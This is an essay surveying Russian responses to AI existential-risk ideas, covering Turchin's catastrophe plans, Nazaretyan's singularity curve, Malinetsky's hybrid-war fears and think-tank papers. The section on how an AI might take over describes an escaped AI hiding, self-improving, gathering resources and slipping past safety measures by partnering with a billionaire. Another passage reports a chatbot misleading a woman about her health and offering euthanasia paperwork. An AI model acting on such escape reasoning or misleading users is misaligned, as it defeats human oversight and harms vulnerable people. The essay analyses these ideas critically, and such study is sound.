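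In "Approaches to the Prevention of Global Catastrophic Risks" (2018), Turchin tried to organize other people's proposals. He thought there were plenty of ideas for preventing catastrophe but no framework for choosing between them or carrying them out in the right order. He divided them into a Plan A, to prevent the catastrophe, and a Plan B, to survive it. Both plans had the same five stages: analysis, planning, funding, low-level action, and high-level action. He plotted the plans against the stages to make a two-dimensional map of every method. He compared methods by how likely each was to succeed, whether it would be ready in time, what else the money could buy, and what new risks it would create.

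Plan B in the accompanying map includes bunkers, space colonies, converted submarines, seed stores and a textbook for rebuilding civilisation. Under Plan C, people who expected to lose everything would leave information about humanity in time capsules and on "eternal disks", and try to preserve the conditions for intelligent life to evolve again.

Most of Plan B would be useless against a hostile superintelligence. A submarine might save its crew from a pandemic or a nuclear war, but not from a machine that used all the matter in the solar system, as in Bostrom's example. One option under Plan A, investing in "super-technologies" so that humanity passes quickly through the dangerous period, could even make things worse. Moving quickly makes sense for a risk that mounts up with time, such as an asteroid impact, but it would also bring superintelligence sooner. Bostrom's advice to speed up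 only the protective technologies is safer, provided people can tell in advance which those are.

Turchin wrote several papers with David Denkenberger, an American engineer who studies how to feed people after a global disaster. Their *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* (2018) sorts AI catastrophes by how advanced the AI is. It argues that different kinds of catastrophe dominate at different stages, so each stage needs its own safety measures. This is a useful correction to the texts that Turchin had translated, which are mostly about the last stage. Even if researchers solved the problem of a superintelligence's goals, a much weaker system could cause a disaster first.

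They also proposed a way to communicate risks to the public. *Global catastrophic and existential risks communication scale* (2021) is modelled on the Torino scale, which astronomers use to show how dangerous an asteroid is. Turchin and Denkenberger prefer colours to probabilities, which they consider ambiguous for existential risks and unable to represent some aspects of them. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's orbit, but nobody can do the equivalent for superintelligence. Its colour would therefore depend on the judgement of whoever chose it, and readers might not realise this.

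### How an AI might take over

Some of Turchin's best ideas are in short posts, which he has been writing for years alongside a great many about bird flu and other outbreaks. In one he complains that people use "superintelligence" for very different things, and he distinguishes seven levels:

| Level | Turchin's description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Above human |
| 2 | The size of Google |
| 3 | A hundred years of humanity's work in one year |
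| 4 | The equivalent of all biological evolution in one year |
| 5 | A "Jupiter brain" that has run a billion simulations of the past |
| 6 | A galactic brain |
| 7 | An IQ of 3^3^3 (about 7.6 trillion) |

Turchin thinks existential risk begins between the second and third levels, and that designing nanobots (microscopic robots) takes more than the third. Bostrom's definition in the FAQ covers everything from level 1 upwards, so showing that machines will soon outthink any individual person doesn't yet show that they could exterminate humanity. Turchin adds that each level needs a minimum amount of code, memory and energy. The minimum amount of code also matters for his argument about aliens, because the code has to fit into a radio message.

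Turchin also argues that an AI that escapes from its owners would have to hide, improve itself and gather resources, tasks he calls mutually exclusive. Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue that self-improvement and resources would help with almost any goal. Turchin argues that pursuing them attracts attention, since a program that takes over a data centre to improve itself is no longer well hidden. "Mutually exclusive" is too strong, because an AI could do a little of each, but the conflict would slow it down and give people time to notice. Turchin thinks an AI that partnered with a power-hungry billionaire would have an advantage. It could presumably buy computers openly, and safety measures designed to catch a runaway program would miss it.

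A further obstacle is that machines still need people to run power stations and factories. Turchin believes that every account of AI catastrophe comes down to a few suggestions about how an AI would replace those people. It might persuade someone to make nanobots from DNA samples sent by post, use programmed bacteria or remote-controlled animals, build robots that build more robots, or keep some people alive as slaves.

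Turchin observes that Yudkowsky worried about "grey goo" around 1999, before he worried about AI. Grey goo means nanobots that copy themselves without limit and eat all living matter, and Turchin calls AI safety "Grey Goo in disguise". But AI would still be a worry if nanobots were impossible, because Turchin's own list includes ordinary robots, which would be slower but would need no new physics or chemistry.

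### Chatbots and immortality

Since chatbots became common, Turchin has also worried about much weaker systems. He says an AI convinced a 30-year-old friend of his that she was having a heart attack. She spent a night in hospital, where the doctors found nothing. Later the AI convinced her that she had incurable depression and offered to help her prepare documents for euthanasia. This is a single anecdote, but a classification of harms by stages would put this kind near the beginning.

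He also opposes how companies restrict their models. He argues that the more companies censor their models, the larger the black market for uncensored ones will become, so everyday alignment work does more harm than good. This doesn't follow without an estimate of that market's size. Restrictions also stop people who would never look for an illegal model.

In 2025 Turchin tested whether a model can detect its own fabrications. He asked Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet for a complete bibliography of Bostrom, and it began to invent titles from about the seventieth article. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 identified the invented titles, and Claude gave almost the same answers when he asked it in a new window to rate its own list. Turchin also checked the titles by hand. He found that he could remove false entries by telling the model to predict which ones it was likely to invent and leave them out. One bibliography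 is a very small test, but the result is encouraging for efforts to make AI systems flag gaps in their knowledge.

Turchin still hopes for rescue. In one paper, he considers futures in which a malevolent AI tortures people, and the suffering of people who have already died. He looks for at least a theoretical remedy in "indexical uncertainty", a person's uncertainty about which of several identical observers he is. Another paper is about surviving the end of the universe. He considers this urgent because people may soon have to choose a superintelligence's final goals, and because nobody can live for ever in a universe that ends.

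His more practical project is a "sideload", a chatbot that imitates him using a very long prompt. The prompt contains about 500 rules describing his personality, as well as diaries, poetry and other texts. After about a month's work, he judged that one answer in five was exactly what he would have said, in both facts and style. A shorter version of about 200,000 tokens (words or parts of words) works on most language models.

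Because of this experience, Turchin now argues that the main risk comes from particular prompts, and from the conversations and agents that start from them, more than from the models themselves. A powerful enough prompt could move from one model to another, so making a single model safe would not contain it. He once speculated that humanity might be only one prompt away from artificial general intelligence, if somebody found instructions that made a model accumulate knowledge. His experiment supports only part of this, because the sideload gives similar results only in models of similar intelligence, so the model still matters a good deal. He has published the sideload for anyone to run.

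## How did Russian scholars, futurists and critics respond?

Turchin's translations reached Russian scientists who already had their own theory of a coming crisis. Sergei Kurdyumov, the physicist after whom the synergetics website is named, had directed the Keldysh Institute of Applied Mathematics in Moscow. He specialised in "blow-up regimes" (режимы с обострением), processes in which a quantity grows towards infinity in a finite time. A physical quantity can't become infinite, so the model holds only until the process changes. Several Russian scholars have viewed the whole of history in much the same way.

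The website files Bostrom's paper on existential risks under "Philosophy and synergetics". Its banner carries questions about where the world is going, how to manage risk, and whether subjects as different as physics and psychology can share one point of view. The paper suited these interests well because it put asteroids, wars and superintelligence into a single classification.

Yudkowsky's chapter on AI suits them less well, because synergetics studies order that arises without a designer. Yudkowsky thought relying on such order was one of the ways an AI could come to destroy the world. Researchers might combine algorithms that happened to work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and simply believe that it would be friendly. He preferred the methods of civil engineers, who cannot predict whether an arbitrary structure will carry a 30-ton lorry but can design a bridge that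 will. He also compared early hopes for neural networks to alchemy. Neural networks turned out to be far more capable than that comparison suggests, but people still understand them much less well than bridges.

### Nazaretyan's turning point

Akop Nazaretyan, a psychologist, was a leading Russian exponent of Big History, which treats everything since the Big Bang as one story. He set out his forecast in the book *Nonlinear Future* (2013). His summary from the same year, *Середина XXI века* ("The Middle of the 21st Century"; Nazaretyan, 2013), argues that the great transitions in the history of life and society have followed a simple logarithmic formula for 4.5 billion years, each preceded by a crisis. In his account, the transitions kept happening "as if on schedule" despite continental drift, volcanic eruptions and the eventual appearance of creatures with technology and free will.

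In a law of this kind, each interval between transitions is shorter than the last by the same factor. If the factor is *a*, the *n*th transition comes at time *t*\* − *T*/*a*ⁿ, where *t*\* is the date the series ends and *T* is the time from its start to that date. Suppose the factor is three and the first interval lasts three billion years. The next two last one billion and about 333 million years. All the intervals together never add up to more than 4.5 billion years, however many there are. About 300 years remain before *t*\* after 15 transitions, and a little over one year remains after 20.

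Nazaretyan's extrapolation runs out around the middle of the twenty-first century. He does not believe that history will then move infinitely fast. He asks what real event could lie behind the mathematical result, and describes three possibilities in the language of synergetics:

| Outcome | What would happen |
|---|---|
| Simple attractor | Civilisation collapses, then the biosphere, and the Earth ends up like the Moon or Mars |
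| Horizontal strange attractor | Civilisation stays at its peak of complexity for a while, then declines |
| Vertical strange attractor | Mind, probably superhuman by then, becomes a force on a cosmic scale |

He finds the first easy to imagine, through war with cheap new weapons, ecological disaster or biological degeneration. He likens the second to the "bright communist tomorrow". He also argues that most planets that reach such a crisis fail, so the Earth may be one of very few where every transition so far has gone well. This argument resembles the reasoning about observers and survival in the papers Turchin translated.

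The law depends heavily on which events count as transitions. People know more about recent history and tend to divide it more finely, which would make the intervals shrink even if nothing had sped up. Korotayev (2018), the historian who edited a transhumanist collection with Valeria Pride, partly answers this objection in *Горизонты XXI века* ("Horizons of the 21st Century"). He found that an extremely simple function, with a singularity around 2029, almost perfectly fits a list of events compiled by the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, which runs from the origin of our galaxy to the decoding of DNA. Kurzweil did not know about the function, so he cannot have chosen events to fit it, but he could still have had the same bias towards recent ones.

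Nazaretyan also uses the law to reject the idea that outside events caused the great turning points, including the extinction of the dinosaurs. He says an impact could not explain the strict timing. However, geologists have very good evidence that a large asteroid hit the Earth 66 million years ago, which is a reason to doubt a formula that cannot account for it.

Forecasters have found the same kind of curve elsewhere. *Глобальное общество как точка сингулярности* ("Global Society as a Point of Singularity") distinguishes a technological singularity, which it associates with Kurzweil, from a demographic one and from the historical one that Nazaretyan and other Russians describe. It argues that infinite speed is impossible, so something must happen to society or to the process itself. In the demographic case, the change was undramatic. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted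 a hyperbola to past population figures, and it reached infinity on 13 November 2026. Within about a decade of the forecast, growth began to slow because people had fewer children, and the population is now a little over eight billion. *Сингулярность XXI века в контексте Большой истории* ("The 21st-Century Singularity in the Context of Big History") likewise expects global evolution to slow in the long run.

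Nazaretyan's curve and Yudkowsky's argument both lead to something called a singularity, but only Yudkowsky's argument is about a self-improving machine. It relies on recursive self-improvement, which cannot start until somebody builds a capable enough AI. Nazaretyan's curve would reach the same date if computers had never existed. The curve therefore cannot show that superintelligence is near, and evidence that AI is improving quickly does little to confirm the curve.

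### Would a superintelligence be wise?

Nazaretyan explains humanity's survival so far by what he calls the law of techno-humanitarian balance, under which a society needs better cultural restraints as its weapons and tools become more powerful. New technology protects a society from droughts and enemies but makes it more vulnerable to a rash leader or a change in the public mood. Societies that became powerful without learning restraint wrecked their environment or lost a war, and so disappeared. As evidence, he points out that killings have fallen relative to population over thousands of years, while weapons have become far deadlier.

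He applied the same reasoning to AI and concluded that the usual fear of hostile machines rests on two false contrasts, between artificial and natural minds and between intelligence and morality. Language and culture shape even an adult's reflexes, so in his view the modern human mind is already artificial, and moving it to a different physical base should matter less than futurologists imagine. He also argued that intelligence retains the memory of the disasters in which it developed, and saw no reason why that memory would be lost in a machine. In his view, a mind with great power and little restraint would not be viable. He therefore considered wars between people and cyborgs a good subject for films but an unlikely future.

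Nazaretyan's argument is the most direct Russian challenge to Friendly AI, because it implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine will need little help in becoming friendly. But his law depends on many societies failing until the more restrained ones are left, and a first superintelligence would have no such history behind it. Even if a reckless machine eventually destroyed itself, it might destroy people first. Yudkowsky's chapter, on the same website as Bostrom's paper, offers the further objection that human minds occupy a tiny part of the range of possible minds, and that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia.

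Nazaretyan's point about memory is stronger than it seemed in 2013. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including the history of human disasters, so they do not start from nothing. But a system can learn what people regret without sharing that regret, so Muehlhauser and Bostrom's distinction between ability and motive still holds.

Nazaretyan thought the danger came from people. He believed civilisation would survive only if the human mind outgrew its loyalty to religion, nation and class, and he saw merging with machines as a possible help. The brain has groups of neurons that produce fear and anger. According to him, these become easier to trigger when they go unused for a long time, so people at peace start looking for a quarrel and then for an ideology to justify it. A mind that no longer depended on these neurons might keep its aims steady. In any event, he expected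 the history of "biological" man to end during the century. A transhumanist could have agreed with almost all of this, but not with his confidence that the machines would be civilised.

### The primitive machine and the nuclear war

Malinetsky heads a department at Kurdyumov's old institute and has edited a collection on synergetics and blow-up regimes. He and two colleagues take a gloomier view of AI in *Искусственный интеллект как проблема культуры* ("Artificial Intelligence as a Cultural Problem"; Akhromeeva, Malinetsky and Posashkov, 2020). They fear that a primitive AI will wreck the economy, politics and human life during a "hybrid war" between nuclear powers, not that AI will surpass people and manipulate them.

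Their reason is that each side will want its weapons to decide faster than the other side's, and people will become too slow to take part. They quote the analyst Sergei Karelov, who expected AI systems to replace the hotline between leaders and exchange billions of clarifying questions in the time two people would need for one conversation. Akhromeeva and her colleagues think this would be fatal, because once a computer error can decide the fate of the world, catastrophe is only a matter of time. They cite an essay by the Polish writer Stanisław Lem in which systems that work at unheard-of speed also make mistakes at that speed.

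The argument doesn't depend on assumptions about recursive self-improvement or a machine's hidden aims, which makes it easier to accept than Yudkowsky's. But it doesn't show that the larger danger is unreal. Akhromeeva and colleagues take the ranking from a conversation between the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the physicist Max Tegmark, and present both men as having radically changed their minds. This is misleading in Tegmark's case. The Future of Life Institute, which he leads, organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in training the largest models and asked whether people should develop minds that might outnumber and replace them.

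Akhromeeva and colleagues also use a version of the prisoner's dilemma to argue that a machine could not make such decisions well. Two suspects each get three years if both deny the crime and one year if both confess. If only one confesses, he gets five years and the other goes free. They say no calculation can tell a suspect what to do, so he must rely on intuition and principle. They compare him to a leader considering a disarming nuclear strike.

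In fact the calculation is easy. If the other man denies the crime, a suspect gets three years for denying it and five for confessing. If the other man confesses, the suspect goes free for denying it and gets one year for confessing. A suspect who cares only about his own sentence should therefore always deny it. But two such suspects get three years each, when they could have had one each by both confessing. So the example supports their fear of automated weapons better than it supports their belief in the limits of calculation, because two machines could easily do this calculation and reach the worse result.

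Yet on morality, Akhromeeva and colleagues are closer to Bostrom than to Nazaretyan. They say that nobody can derive "thou shalt not kill" by logic, since killing and stealing sometimes benefit the person who does them, so the prohibition has to come from culture. If so, a machine that was very good at solving problems would have no reason to acquire a conscience, which is close to what Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue. They use the point to argue that people should stay in charge, and do not discuss how to give the machine a conscience.

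They find some hope in synergetics, which holds that at a "bifurcation point", where a complex system can go in more than one direction, a small and precise action may determine which way it goes. They believe humanity is at such a point now, and recall that governments managed to ban chemical and biological weapons. That comparison is less encouraging for AI than for weapons, because governments could give up poison gas without giving up much else, while the software that selects a target is similar to software used in hospitals and online shops.

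### Policy specialists

Karelov was also one of five contributors to *Международные и социальные последствия использования технологий искусственного интеллекта* (2018) ("International and Social Consequences of the Use of AI Technologies"), a working paper from the Russian International Affairs Council, a foreign-policy think tank in Moscow. The paper opens by calling apocalyptic talk about AI groundless. The introduction then warns that "strong" AI, able to make its own conscious decisions, could upset the world order, and that a new arms race is a real danger. According to the introduction, states are unlikely to let humanitarian considerations stand in their way. A chapter on "AI nationalism" fills 20 of the paper's 60 pages.

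Not all the contributors shared the calm tone of the introduction. D. R. Sheftelovich describes superintelligence accurately in a single paragraph. The main danger, he writes, is that people will set the wrong goals for a strong AI that has large resources and takes no account of human interests. He refers readers to Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for possible solutions. He calls the machine "сверх-интеллект", a hybrid of the two Russian nouns.

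Sheftelovich declined to predict when strong AI would arrive because it depended on problems of unknown difficulty. He cited Fermat's last theorem, which took 350 years to prove. He also described how the line between weak and strong AI moves. At the start of 2016, people thought that playing the board game Go required strong AI, but after the program AlphaGo beat a champion that March, they considered Go a problem for weak AI. People may keep redefining "strong" AI, which is a good reason not to wait for its arrival before starting to worry.

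A. G. Kolonin, who writes as a specialist in general AI, goes further. He lists six threats, among them 3D-printed assassination drones, an arms race and mass unemployment. The fourth is any system, military or domestic, that can set its own goals. Those goals may conflict with human ones, and the system's speed and powers of prediction would make it much better at achieving its own. He says the research community has not properly studied this threat or recognised its scale. The complaint was fair, since the introduction to the same publication dismisses the threat.

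Kolonin still regards strong AI as inevitable and, in the very long run, as humanity's salvation. He takes his view of evolution from the cyberneticist Valentin Turchin (not Alexey Turchin, who translated Bostrom). In this view, complexity has grown from atoms to cells to societies, and only a non-biological form of information can outlive the solar system and preserve the "information code" of civilisation. Alexey Turchin's Plan C would preserve something similar, but only as a last resort.

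Kolonin also says that people need not understand natural intelligence to build an artificial one, just as they can build a rocket without knowing how birds fly. This is probably true, and the same possibility frightened Yudkowsky. Rocket engineers understand the rockets they build, but Kolonin himself complains that nobody can check the decisions of deep neural networks in advance or properly analyse them afterwards. He puts some hope in research on "explainable" AI.

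The Russian state has meanwhile treated strong AI as something to develop. Its 2019 national AI strategy includes "universal (strong)" AI among the aims of promising research. Akhromeeva and colleagues, who quote the strategy at length, were astonished to find this in an official document. They wrote that, translated out of bureaucratic language, it described a fairy-tale wizard who could go nobody knows where and fetch nobody knows what.

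### Cosmism and the charge of Western ideology

Conservative critics object to transhumanism as a whole. They see it as a Western ideology that treats people as machines to repair or replace, and some propose Russian cosmism as the national alternative. Malinetsky belongs to the Izborsk Club, a circle of nationalist and conservative intellectuals, some of whom have supported this alternative.

His article with Akhromeeva and Posashkov contains a mild form of the argument. They write that culture and conscience regulate "our civilisation", while law regulates the West. They regard the attempt to reduce human activity to rational problem-solving as a relic of the industrial age, when people were cogs, and they take a Dan Brown thriller as a sign of the new religion of technology. The contrast with the West is the least convincing part, because their own case against worshipping machines draws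 on the Western writers Martin Heidegger, William Golding, Norbert Wiener and Roger Penrose.

Transhumanists reply that Fyodorov was their forerunner. They have a strong case on defeating death, since his plan went further than anything KrioRus promises. But he was also a Christian who thought the living shared a duty to resurrect all their ancestors, and KrioRus has a narrower aim in freezing paying customers. Still, Bernstein found that Russian cryonicists were concerned with kinship, which brings them somewhat closer to Fyodorov than their critics allow.

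Superintelligence is barely part of this dispute. Fyodorov died in 1903 and expressed no view on machines with their own goals. The charge of foreign origin applies more to the analysis of AI risk than to the wish for immortality, but it doesn't affect whether the analysis is correct.

Nazaretyan was proud of the cosmists without being a conservative. He complained that foreign authors had usually never heard of them. He said that until the end of the twentieth century, almost the only scientists to suggest that mind might shape the universe were Russian astrophysicists or emigrants from Russia, while serious Western scientists saw mind as a doomed by-product of matter. He noticed that Western opinion had since moved closer to his view, but doubted that books in Russian had caused the change. But he wanted a planetary mind, free of national and religious loyalties, and he thought the revival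 of local fundamentalisms was one of the two forces that would determine whether civilisation survived.
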